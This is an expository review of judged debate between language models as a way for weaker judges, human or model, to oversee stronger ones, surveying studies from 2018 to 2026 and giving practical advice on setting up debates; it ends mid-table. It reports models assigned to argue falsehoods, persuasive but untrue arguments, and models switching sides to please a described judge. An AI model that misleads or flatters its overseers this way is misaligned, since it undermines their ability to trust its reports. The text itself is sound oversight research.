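# Using debate between language models to settle factual disputes and advise decisions

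## What a judged debate is and where the idea came from

In a judged debate, two language models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge decides which answer is correct. The judge may be a person, another model or a panel. Researchers at OpenAI proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Others have since tried it on disputed facts and on questions where someone needs advice.

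In an invented example, the claim is that Napoleon was unusually short for a Frenchman of his time, and the judge does not know whether he was. The first debater argues that he was, because the record made at his death gives his height as five feet two inches. The second debater replies that the record uses French feet and inches, which were longer than English ones, so he was about 168 centimetres tall, at least average for French men of the day. The first debater does not contest the average, but cites the nickname "the little corporal" and English cartoons of a tiny emperor. The second replies that the cartoons are not reliable evidence of his height. The judge looks up the old French inch, finds that it was about 2.7 centimetres against the English 2.54, and rules for the second debater.

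The judge did no research on Napoleon. One debater found the weakness in the other's case, which reduced the dispute to a single fact anyone can quickly look up.

### A second practice with the same name

"Debate" also has another meaning in this literature. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a model answered the same question separately, then read each other's answers and revised their own. After a few rounds, the copies usually agreed. In one of the paper's examples, two copies must count the gems in a treasure chest. One gets 225 and the other 595. After reading the second copy's working, the first changes its answer to 560, and a round later to 595, which is correct.

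A better name for this is multi-agent discussion: several models exchange answers and revise them, and the result comes from agreement or a vote. It has no judge, and no model has to defend a side. An experiment of this kind measures whether the group ends up with the right answer. Whether someone who knows less than the models could tell which of two opponents is right is a different question, and the experiment has no bearing on it. (Even the group's improvement may owe little to the talking: Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, traced most of it to a simple majority vote on the first answers.)

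*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explicitly distinguishes the two practices, but many writers don't. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) cites the 2018 proposal under the heading "Multiagent Debate", next to the work of Du and colleagues. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* mentions that the copies converged instead of convincing a judge, but still presents their success as part of the same line of research. Anyone who reads that "debate improves factual accuracy" should first check whether the experiment had a judge.

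### The argument of 2018

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Christiano had been looking for ways to break a hard question into easier ones that a model could answer honestly, and Irving later told Quanta Magazine that debate "became a variant of that scheme".

Two debaters see a question and state their answers. They take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one debater's win is the other's loss.

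Irving and colleagues use the board game Go to explain how debate could help a judge who could not answer the question alone. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's opening move is good. But if a second copy of the program plays the best reply it can find, and the two continue until the game ends, the novice can count the score. The novice follows only one of an enormous number of possible lines of play, but that line is evidence about the rest because both players were trying to win.

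They also put the point in terms of complexity theory, the study of how much work different problems take. Let H be a judge who can make only quick checks, and let H(q, x, y) = 1 mean that the judge sides with the first debater, Alice, on question q after reading her statement x and her opponent Bob's reply y. If Alice spoke alone, she would need only some x that satisfies the judge. With Bob present, there must be an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for *every* y Bob could choose. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and "for every". With enough turns and perfect play on both sides, a quick judge can settle any question in the class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it runs.

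In their example, Alice states how many primes lie below some very large number and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half and gives counts for the two parts, and Bob again names one that is wrong. For a range of about a million numbers, about twenty rounds narrow the dispute to a single number. The judge tests whether that number is prime and otherwise only adds and subtracts. If Alice's original counts were correct, Bob cannot name a half with a wrong count.

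Irving and colleagues rightly call these results analogies, since disputes about masks or monetary policy cannot be halved repeatedly until only a checkable number remains. For ordinary questions, the scheme depends on their central claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question, and they list reasons for doubt. People may believe whatever they want to hear. Many judgments weigh several lines of evidence together, while a debate follows one. Some arguments depend on concepts that the judge cannot grasp.

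The original scheme differed from most later work in two ways. First, Irving and colleagues meant debate as a way to train models. After training, a model could state its answer without a debate, whereas someone who wants to settle a dispute today runs the debate and reads it. Second, the debaters of 2018 were free to choose their answers and could even agree, while many later experiments assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one. Assigning answers makes scoring easy, but it also means that the experimenters instruct one model to mislead.

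### The digit experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue, so Irving and colleagues tested a game without words, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six of its inked pixels, picked at random. Two debaters, both search programs, had access to the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one. They took turns choosing a single pixel to reveal to the judge, and they could not fake any.

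| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar free to change its claim | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures give the share of images on which the judge was right. In the last column, an image counts as a win for the honest debater only if it beat each of the nine possible lies about that image. The gap between the last two columns shows that a liar who must name the lie in advance and stick to it does far worse than one who can adapt.

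This is weak evidence about arguments in language, though. Every pixel was guaranteed to be genuine, and few real disputes have evidence that reliable. The only comparison was with random pixels, so part of the gain may come from having someone informed choose what to show, with or without an opponent. Some lies also worked even though the pixels were genuine. The judge often mistook a 5 for an 8, probably because debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest player could not point to the blank space where an 8 would have had ink.

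### The premise as an assumption

The central claim should be treated as an assumption, and many of the later studies in effect test it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already raised the question of whether it holds outside "easily fact-checkable statements". *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a condition, saying that debate rewards honesty as long as the winning strategies inform the judge rather than trick or exhaust them.

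*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a later study that trained models through debate, reports that pointing out an opponent's mistakes seemed considerably easier to learn than persuading the judge of the correct solution. A judge can therefore rightly distrust one answer and still not know the correct one. The effect of debate also depends on the judge. In the newest direct test, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues found that debate helped human judges correct their judgments but did not do the same for weaker AI models.

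Irving and Askell (2019) had raised this concern in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They argued that debate could amplify a judge's strengths or biases. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust could reach conclusions well beyond their unaided ability, while a judge who enjoys having a bias confirmed would reward debaters for feeding it. Progress in machine learning would not show which kind of judge most people are, so they proposed running debates with humans as both debaters and the judge, without waiting for better models. The debates would use questions where the experimenters knew the answer and the judge did not.

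Their informal trials showed how easily such a debate can go wrong. In one, on theoretical computer science, even the layperson who watched the whole debate sided with the dishonest debater, having misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't correct the misunderstanding because they hadn't noticed it. In the next trial, the judge could ask questions throughout.

### What the studies compare and measure

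To find out whether a debate helped, researchers need a baseline. The simplest is an unaided judge, who sees the question and the candidate answers but no arguments.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may question the adviser. The answer is assigned at random, so the adviser argues for the wrong one half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training a model on human approval, where the model may learn to sound right instead of being right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge. But an ordinary assistant is not assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a win over consultancy does not show that debate beats asking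 a good model.

Some studies therefore use open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. Elasky and colleagues do this, and in their debates a critic model replaces the second debater and says whether it agrees with the proposed answer and why. In double consultancy, two advisers argue separately for opposing answers and the judge reads both. Comparing this with debate helps to show how much the debaters' replies to each other matter.

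A judge's prior belief is what the judge thinks before hearing any argument. Michael and colleagues limited its influence by using hidden evidence, meaning that the debaters could read a source, in this case science fiction stories, that the judge could not. In 91% of debates, the judge began within five points of fifty-fifty. By contrast, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people about COVID-19, a subject on which nearly everyone already has a view. Even a correct general view can mislead. Someone who rightly believes that masks work may hesitate to accept the true claim that home-made cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Unless researchers measure prior belief or include an unaided judge for comparison, they cannot distinguish what the judge learned from the debate from what the judge already knew.

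A harmful reversal happens when a judge is right before hearing the arguments and wrong afterward. Average accuracy can hide such reversals. If a debate corrects ten judges and misleads ten others, average accuracy stays the same. The corresponding fault in debaters is persuasiveness without truth. A debater's persuasiveness is how often it wins the verdict, whichever side it argues.

Calibration is the match between confidence and success: of all the claims to which a well-calibrated judge gives 80%, about 80% turn out true. The Brier score is a common way to put a number on a judge's stated probabilities. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and lower is better. For a judge who says 80%:

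- if the claim is true, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04;
- if the claim is false, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Judges in the study by Rahman and colleagues scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where lower is better. A judge who says 50% every time scores 0.25, so these judges did slightly better than that after debate and clearly worse after consultancy.

### Settling a question and helping someone choose

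All these measures except persuasiveness need an answer key. If the debate is about Napoleon's height, for example, an experimenter who knows it can mark the judge right or wrong. Quanta Magazine quotes Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, as saying that the early successes with language models came on test questions with clear answers, which many real questions lack.

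Debate was meant for giving advice from the beginning. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the original proposal, by Irving and colleagues, as a scheme for safely receiving advice from highly capable systems. The proposal's running example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes two weeks. The traveller is the judge, and the question as a whole has no answer key because the best destination depends on what the traveller likes.

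Irving and Askell noted that debate would be most valuable where no other source of truth exists, but that nobody can measure whether it worked in those cases. They proposed starting with questions that have known answers and moving up towards questions of value. An advisory debate does at least contain smaller disputes with answers that can be checked. In a debate about where to go on holiday, for example, a debater who lies about how long a passport takes can lose because of it, though only the traveller can decide whether two weeks of heat are worth a long flight.

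## How to set up a debate over a disputed claim

Anyone setting up a judged debate has to decide how to word the two statements, who argues for which, what the debaters may cite, how they take turns and how the judge records a verdict. The example throughout is a claim that Rahman and colleagues used in their COVID-19 study: homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols (particles small enough to hang in the air) less well than proper surgical masks. The arguments about masks below are invented.

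### Two statements that cannot both be true

Exactly one of the two statements should be true. "Surgical masks block more than cloth masks" and "cloth masks are worth wearing" fail this test, because a judge could accept both.

The simplest method is to have one debater argue that a claim is true and the other that it is false, as Rahman and colleagues did. But the debater on the "false" side needs no position of its own and can quietly swap the claim for a stronger one that is easier to attack. This happened in one of their consultancy sessions, where the consultant had to argue against the true claim that air conditioning had been shown to carry droplets containing the coronavirus. The consultant mentioned a restaurant in Guangzhou where air conditioning may have helped spread droplets, but it blamed the direction of the airflow instead and denied that air conditioning was "a primary transmission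 route", which nobody had claimed. The judge went from "true" with a confidence of 75 to "false" with a confidence of 100.

Carro and colleagues (2026) wrote two rival statements for each question, which gives each debater a definite claim to defend. In a pair about American policy toward supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, one statement was that the policy restricted an existing market, and the other was that it amounted to exploratory research. But two rival statements can both be wrong, so whoever writes them has to rule out a third possibility.

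For the masks, the first statement could be "a two-layer cotton mask sewn at home lets through a larger share of airborne particles than a surgical mask", and the second "a two-layer cotton mask sewn at home lets through no larger share". One of these must be true. Both are narrower than the original claim because they leave out scarves, masks with filter inserts and the way a mask fits the face, so the verdict won't cover those either.

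### Checking the wording

Rahman and colleagues started from claims that experts had labelled true or false against scientific articles. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, screened each claim against six requirements, and the researchers then selected by hand, which left 121 claims:

- the wrong answer had to be plausible to a non-expert;
- people's existing beliefs had to be likely to affect their judgment;
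- reliable sources had to be able to confirm or refute the claim;
- the style could not give the answer away;
- the claim had to resemble what fact-checkers really face;
- it could not be vague or depend on a particular date.

The requirement about existing beliefs served their research question, so someone who only wants to settle a dispute can drop it. The mask claim meets most of the other requirements. A laboratory can measure what a mask lets through, and the answer does not change from month to month. But the original wording calls the surgical masks "proper", which suggests that they are better. A simple test for this kind of flaw is to show someone the two statements without any arguments and ask which one sounds true and why. If their reason comes from the wording rather than a fact, the statement needs rewriting.

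Anyone running many debates should also use roughly equal numbers of true and false claims. Rahman and colleagues did this for their human judges. Their additional set of climate claims, which they gave only to AI judges, had 146 true claims and 37 false ones, so a judge who always answered "true" would have been right about 80% of the time.

A real dispute has no answer key, and even an experiment's answer key can be unreliable. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements for their 2026 study themselves and acknowledge that no domain experts verified them. Before a debate, people in a real dispute can write down which finding would settle it. If they cannot name one, they probably disagree about values or definitions, and a debate over facts won't help much.

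### Assigning sides or letting debaters choose

If the organiser assigns the sides, the judge will hear a case for each statement, but one model will have to argue for something false.

Elasky and colleagues avoid this by leaving the critic free to agree with the proposed answer. The critic takes its position before either model argues, neither can change position afterward, and both can win or lose. But if the critic agrees, nobody argues the other side. A compromise is to let one debater choose a side and assign the opposite side to the other.

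In the mask dispute, the organiser could first ask several fresh copies of a model which statement is true. If the copies disagree, two of them can each argue for their own answer. If they all pick the surgical mask, one copy still has to argue for cotton, and the organiser should not show the judge the poll results until after the verdict.

### Arguing against the model's own view

The harm from assigning a model a side depends on how well it argues for something it would otherwise reject. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using questions of morality and opinion, which have no answer key. One of the questions is whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than they have.

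They put 300 such questions to four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered every question five times and then answered a reworded version. The researchers kept the 145 questions that all four models answered consistently and treated each model's consistent answer as its belief. The models then debated one another in every pairing, with three turns each of about 200 words. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

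All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they believed. Arguing against their beliefs hurt GPT-4o and Gemini most in debates where both sides wrote at the same time. But when GPT-5-chat compared single arguments by the same model, without knowing which side that model believed, it tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest this may be because people put more effort into defending a position they don't believe and produce more elaborate arguments, but they are unsure whether the same applies to AI. A judge should not treat a polished argument as a sign that the model believes it.

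The believed side may have had an advantage because the judge already agreed with it, although the researchers read the advantage as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The four models largely prioritized the same moral norms, and the judge may well have shared them. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing. The researchers suspect that its prior beliefs played a substantial part, but they did not measure those beliefs. For example, a model that argued for padding a trainer's credentials may have lost because the judge disliked the conclusion.

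Even if the advantage is real, it favors the true statement only when the models' beliefs are correct. If a model wrongly believes that cotton filters as well as surgical material, the debater defending the true statement will be weaker.

The study supports telling the debaters nothing about the judge and using the same model for both sides. Carro and colleagues asked models to choose a side after reading a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with the models' own belief. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but rarely switched without the description. In simultaneous debates, o3 beat Gemini 80% of the time even though each argued both sides of every question, so when the debaters are unequal, the verdict may depend more on which model argued each side than on which side is true.

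### Keeping the debaters apart

A model assigned a false statement may also drift toward its opponent's position, because its training to give accurate, qualified answers conflicts with the instruction to defend a falsehood. For example, the cotton debater might write that surgical masks filter better in the laboratory, but that a well-made cotton mask gives comparable protection in daily life. The dispute was only about the laboratory comparison, so the opponent could agree with all of this, and the judge would have nothing to decide.

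In a 2026 study, Carro and colleagues tried to prevent this by restricting how debaters could argue. They matched each pair of specific statements with a pair of general beliefs, one true and one false. For the supersonic policy, the false general belief was that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each debater always had to reason from the general belief on its side and never from the opposing one, even where this contradicted the model's knowledge. It also could not concede. Under these rules, the cotton debater would have to argue from the belief that household fabric filters small particles as well as the material in a surgical mask does, and it could not retreat to "daily life."

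The rule keeps the two positions distinct, but a debater that can never concede will keep repeating a point its opponent has refuted, and the judge loses the information a concession would give. This matters less in an experiment with an answer key. In a real dispute, it seems better to forbid a change of side but allow small concessions, such as admitting that a study the debater cited had tested a different kind of mask.

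### Sources and quotations

For each claim, Rahman and colleagues collected the top 15 results of a web search and built a pool of sources for the debaters to cite. They deliberately included misinformation so that the debater arguing the false side had something to quote, and they often had to search unreliable sites to find it. In a real dispute, nobody knows in advance which sources are wrong, so both debaters should get the same pool, chosen by someone with no stake in the answer.

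Their debaters had to mark each piece of evidence and give the web address of its source. In some versions of the instructions, evidence counted as "verified" if it had both. That is a weak check, since it shows only that the debater pointed to a page. Some debaters were told to put points in their own words and mark only five to ten of them, so the marked words did not have to appear in the source. GPT-4o had also expanded the search results into longer passages, so even an exact quotation might reproduce GPT-4o's wording rather than the source's.

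A stricter organiser can require debaters to quote the original documents word for word. A short program then searches the documents for each quotation and labels it "found" or "not found" before the judge reads the debate.

Using a program to search the sources for each quotation catches invented quotations but not misleading ones. Suppose the cotton debater quotes a study as finding that "the cotton mask performed as well as the surgical mask", but the next sentence in the study limits the result to large droplets. The program will report that it found the quotation. Only an opponent who can read the same study will supply the missing sentence, which is the best reason for giving both debaters the same pool of sources.

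### Turns, rounds and length

In a sequential debate, the second debater reads the first one's argument before replying in the same round. In a simultaneous debate, both write at once and see only the earlier rounds. A sequential debate reads more naturally because each speech can answer the one before it. But the second debater gets an extra chance to attack, and the first can't answer its last speech.

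The 2025 study by Carro and colleagues compared the two formats. In the sequential version, each pair of models debated every question twice, with each model opening once, for a total of 290 debates per pair. If speaking second made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them and rarely more than 162. In every pair but o3 against Gemini, five of the six, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain.

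However, the design may exaggerate the second speaker's advantage. The opening debater chose its side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with it, and often chose a side it did not believe. In those cases, the second debater had to argue the side the models themselves favoured. The actual judge had instructions to be objective and did not play the person described, so the second speaker may have benefited partly from having the better side. Taking turns to open would not remove this problem, because the opener always chose first.

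The first speaker can also have the advantage. *When Order Matters* (2026) deals with first-speaker bias in debates where several models speak in sequence. Simultaneous turns do not remove the problem, because the judge still reads one argument first. Rahman and colleagues found that whether the correct debater spoke first affected GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge more than it affected that of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model.

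The remedy is to swap the order. After a simultaneous debate, the organiser can reverse the two arguments in each round and give the new transcript to a fresh judge, as Carro and colleagues did in both studies. A sequential debate has to be run again with the other debater opening, because reversing the transcript would put the second speaker's replies before the arguments they answer. Simultaneous turns with a swap are therefore the better default. In either format, human judges cannot forget the first version, so each order needs a different person.

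Debates commonly have three rounds, which Rahman and colleagues used for opening arguments, rebuttals and closing arguments. They suggested that debaters give about 100 words of context and another 100 of evidence per turn. The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues allowed only 100 words, to hold the attention of human judges. A short limit suits a dispute that depends on one measurement, as the mask dispute does. A longer limit gives a debater room to explain why a study tested the wrong mask, but also more room to obscure the point. Both sides should have the same limit.

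The organiser also has to decide whether the judge may ask questions. Rahman and colleagues let judges question either debater after each round. A judge who thinks "lets through" refers to the wearer's breath escaping at the edges can then find out that the dispute is about the fabric. Elasky and colleagues left questions out because they had no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary runs with a model as judge. Questions also make swapping harder, since a judge who reads the arguments in a different order may ask different questions. Allowing questions is probably worthwhile for a single debate with a human judge, but probably not for hundreds of debates with a model as judge.

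### Recording the verdict

The judge should give an answer and a confidence level before reading any argument, and again at the end, to reveal any switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Rahman and colleagues also asked for a written reason, which shows what the verdict was based on.

Rahman and colleagues' study and the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues both asked for an answer and a separate confidence from 0 to 100. That scale can confuse people. One of Rahman and colleagues' judges began with "true" at a confidence of 20. The judge presumably meant "true, but I'm not at all sure", since someone who thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true should answer "false".

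A clearer question is "How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that the first statement is true?" Suppose a judge says 70 before the mask debate and 90 afterward. If laboratory tests later confirm the statement, the judge's Brier score improves from 0.09 to 0.01.

The final question to the judge should also be about truth. In their 2025 study, Carro and colleagues asked the judge both which debater was more convincing and which answer was right. Asking who was more convincing may be unavoidable for moral questions. In a debate about masks, however, a judge can easily find the cotton debater more convincing and still think that surgical masks filter better, and only the judge's opinion about the masks should count as the verdict.

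### Signs of a badly run debate

If both debaters end up saying the same thing, the judge can only choose between their styles. The organiser can easily test for this by removing the names from the closing arguments and asking someone which statement each argument supports. If they can't tell, the debate needs another run with a stricter rule about the line of argument. Agreement before the debate between models that were free to choose is different, because it may mean that the answer is clear or that the models share the same mistake.

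Invented quotations make a verdict unreliable if the judge relied on them, and the organiser can often tell this from the judge's written reason. If the judge chose cotton because of a study that the program could not find in the sources, the organiser should discard the verdict and give a corrected debate to a new judge. Deleting the quotation and asking the same judge again is not enough, because that judge has already read it.

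If the verdict flips when the debaters swap order, it came from the order rather than the arguments, and the result is "undecided", however confident the judge was each time. A verdict that stays the same can still be worthless if the judge would have reached it without reading the debate, so the organiser should compare it with the answer the judge gave at the start.

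## Whether the judge can see the evidence

A judge in the mask dispute could read the laboratory studies in full or see only the sentences that the debaters quote from them. Debate has helped most clearly when judges saw only the quotations. When judges could see everything, they usually did better with debate than with consultancy, but not consistently better than when they worked alone.

### Stories the judge could skim

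Two studies from 2022 tested written arguments on QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 freelance writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer. Each argument could be at most 500 characters, with one to three short quotations from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

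Judges had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. They had access to all the evidence, since they could scroll through the whole story, but it was too long to read in that time. For each question, some judges saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the story with both the quotations and the arguments.

The quotations helped judges, but adding the arguments did not. About half the questions had a wrong answer that hurried readers had often chosen and careful readers had rated the most tempting. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations, and 71.7% with the quotations and the arguments. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had ignored the arguments because they mistrusted them. Even so, judges were slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, whether or not the answer was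 right.

The writers had worked separately, so neither side answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, tested whether adding rebuttals would help. They hired writers to rebut the existing arguments and gave judges five minutes per judgment, again with the story on screen. The 16 judges were the better-performing half of a trial group.

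One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped a group of people. The right answer was to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. A second writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which a judge could confirm by looking through the text.

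Judges could also abstain. At first the payments made it worthwhile to answer when at least 60% sure, and later only when at least 75% sure. These are the results after both rounds of argument, next to those of judges who saw only the story and the quotations:

| Payment rule | What the judge saw | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer if 60% sure | Story and quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
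| Answer if 60% sure | The same, plus arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Answer if 75% sure | Story and quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Answer if 75% sure | The same, plus arguments and rebuttals | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference to accuracy under either rule. Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals above 7 out of 10 on average, for right and wrong answers alike, so bad writing was probably not the cause. The questions may have been part of the problem, since some were about things like a story's mood, where both answers were partly defensible.

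### Taking the story away

Michael and colleagues used harder questions from the same collection but hid the story from the judge. In each turn, the debaters could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. Quotations were highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided after each round whether to continue, though each extra round slightly lowered their score. Of the 19 participants, 12 belonged to New York University's debate team. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as debater and consultant, always with a human judge.

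| | Human debaters or consultant | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 84% | 78% |
| Consultancy | 74% | 80% |

The figures give the share of sessions in which the judge was right. With human debaters, the gap between debate and consultancy has a p-value of 0.04, so if the two formats were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 25. The researchers estimated that the best achievable score was about 92.5%, because some questions were arguable or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

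This evidence is encouraging but modest. It rests on 154 debates and 96 consultancies. The debates began in February 2023 and the consultancies only in June, with a partly different set of people. Michael and colleagues partly checked whether these differences affected the results, but a properly randomised comparison would be more convincing.

The experiments detected no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was material it had already quoted. Judges believed human consultants who argued for the wrong answer 40% of the time, but believed GPT-4 only 13% of the time, so consultancy with GPT-4 was less dangerous than with a skilled person. These results cover one model in 2023, and debate between models did beat consultancy in experiments a year later.

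### Why the second group of judges did better

The most obvious change is that judges in 2023 could not see the story, only the arguments and quotations. In 2022, judges could ignore the arguments and skim the story for the answer, and many did.

The debaters also faced different pressure. In 2022, a writer knew that at most one rebuttal would follow, and the judge could not ask questions. In 2023, the debate went on until the judge was satisfied, so a debater who lied might have to defend the lie for several more rounds. Michael and colleagues think both changes made the arguments more useful. They had also recruited experienced debaters and excluded questions that a reader could answer from one or two sentences of the story.

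However, the two groups asked different questions. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who read arguments with judges who had the same quotations and no arguments. Michael and colleagues compared two opponents with a single consultant who was wrong half the time, and never showed judges the quotations alone. Both results may therefore be right, and arguments may add little once a judge has good quotations from both sides.

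### The same comparison with nothing hidden

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports debates with and without hidden evidence on nine sets of questions, with language models as both debaters and judges. In three sets, including QuALITY, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Five sets, which covered mathematics, logic, science and common misconceptions, had no article, so the judge had the same information as the debaters. The last set combined text with images that everyone could see. One collection of very difficult science questions was used in two of the sets, once with a hidden article that explained the answer and once without an article.

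The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model. Four models served as judges, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, although the consultant again had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Against an unaided judge, the results depended on whether there was a hidden article:

| Judge | Debate against the unaided judge, article hidden | Debate against the unaided judge, text questions with nothing hidden |
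|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so its results as a judge provide little evidence about whether debate helps a weaker judge. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were weaker than the debaters, and Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped these judges slightly or not at all when nothing was hidden from them. Debate also made no clear difference on the questions with images (p = 0.11).

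They also gave judges the hidden article and had them answer without any debate. Every judge, even Gemma 7B, did better this way than with a debate about the article. If the laboratory studies of masks are short enough for the judge to read, the organiser should simply hand them over.

A further comparison used open consultancy, in which a single consultant chooses which answer to argue for. The consultant could read the article and chose the right answer on 88% of the questions. Judges mostly agreed with it whether it was right or wrong. When one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it, judges noticed the wrong choices far more often but also rejected more of the right ones. On questions where the article was hidden from the judge, accuracy was higher overall with the single consultant, because wrong choices were too rare for catching them to make up for the right answers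 rejected.

### Does debate mainly find the right passage?

These results suggest that much of debate's success with hidden evidence comes from debaters finding the relevant passages in a long text and showing them to a judge who has no access to it. Elasky and colleagues interpret the earlier studies partly in this way.

There is a good deal of evidence that debate helps judges by showing them quotations from the source. In experiments from 2022, judges benefited from quotations but not from arguments. Kenton and colleagues found that debate reliably improved on an unaided judge only when there was an article to quote from, as Khan and colleagues had also found in 2024. Judges did better still when they read the whole article. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference, as one would expect if most of the useful quotations appeared in the opening arguments.

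The study by Michael and colleagues is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, that judges only need to see more of the text. Human consultants in the study quoted more of the story than debaters did, an average of 5.8% against 3.5%, yet judges did worse with consultants.

A consultant who is defending the wrong answer has an incentive to quote misleading passages. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and has an incentive to show the judge that evidence. This is still retrieval, but it works because two people with opposite interests search the story.

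Michael and colleagues suggest that if a debater makes a claim and a well-informed opponent cannot refute it, the judge has a reason to believe it even without a quotation. This is plausible, and it would explain how debaters managed with less quoted text. To test it, researchers could hide the story and give one group of judges a full debate and another group only the quotations from both sides. If the second group did just as well, the arguments would be unnecessary. Parrish and colleagues made nearly this comparison, but their judges could also see the story.

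When the judge can't see the evidence, retrieval therefore probably accounts for much of debate's advantage over an unaided judge, but it cannot explain a gain when the judge already has all the evidence.

### Code and puzzles in full view

Elasky and colleagues looked for such a gain on two kinds of problem that a computer can mark. The first was a set of 976 programming problems, where a solution is correct if it passes tests that the models cannot see. The second was ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, and only an exact match counts as correct.

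A strong model wrote a solution to each problem. A second copy of the same model, the critic, then said whether it agreed and why, and both argued for two rounds. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the first model defended its own solution without a critic. The unaided judge saw only the problem and the solution.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1 because accuracy can flatter a judge who always says the same thing. Suppose that 80 of 100 programs are correct and the judge approves all of them. The judge is 80% accurate but has not caught a single error. Macro-F1 starts by scoring the two labels, "correct" and "incorrect", separately. For each label:

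F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is how often the judge is right when using a label, and recall is the share of programs deserving the label that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". The judge who approves everything gets 0.89 and 0 on these, so the macro-F1 is only 0.44. A judge who approves 75 of the 80 good programs and rejects 15 of the 20 bad ones gets a macro-F1 of 0.84.

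The table shows results for five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. One point is 0.01 of macro-F1. The last two columns show how often the judge had done some checking of its own, counting only correct verdicts.

| Task | Debater and critic | Judge | Gain of debate over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
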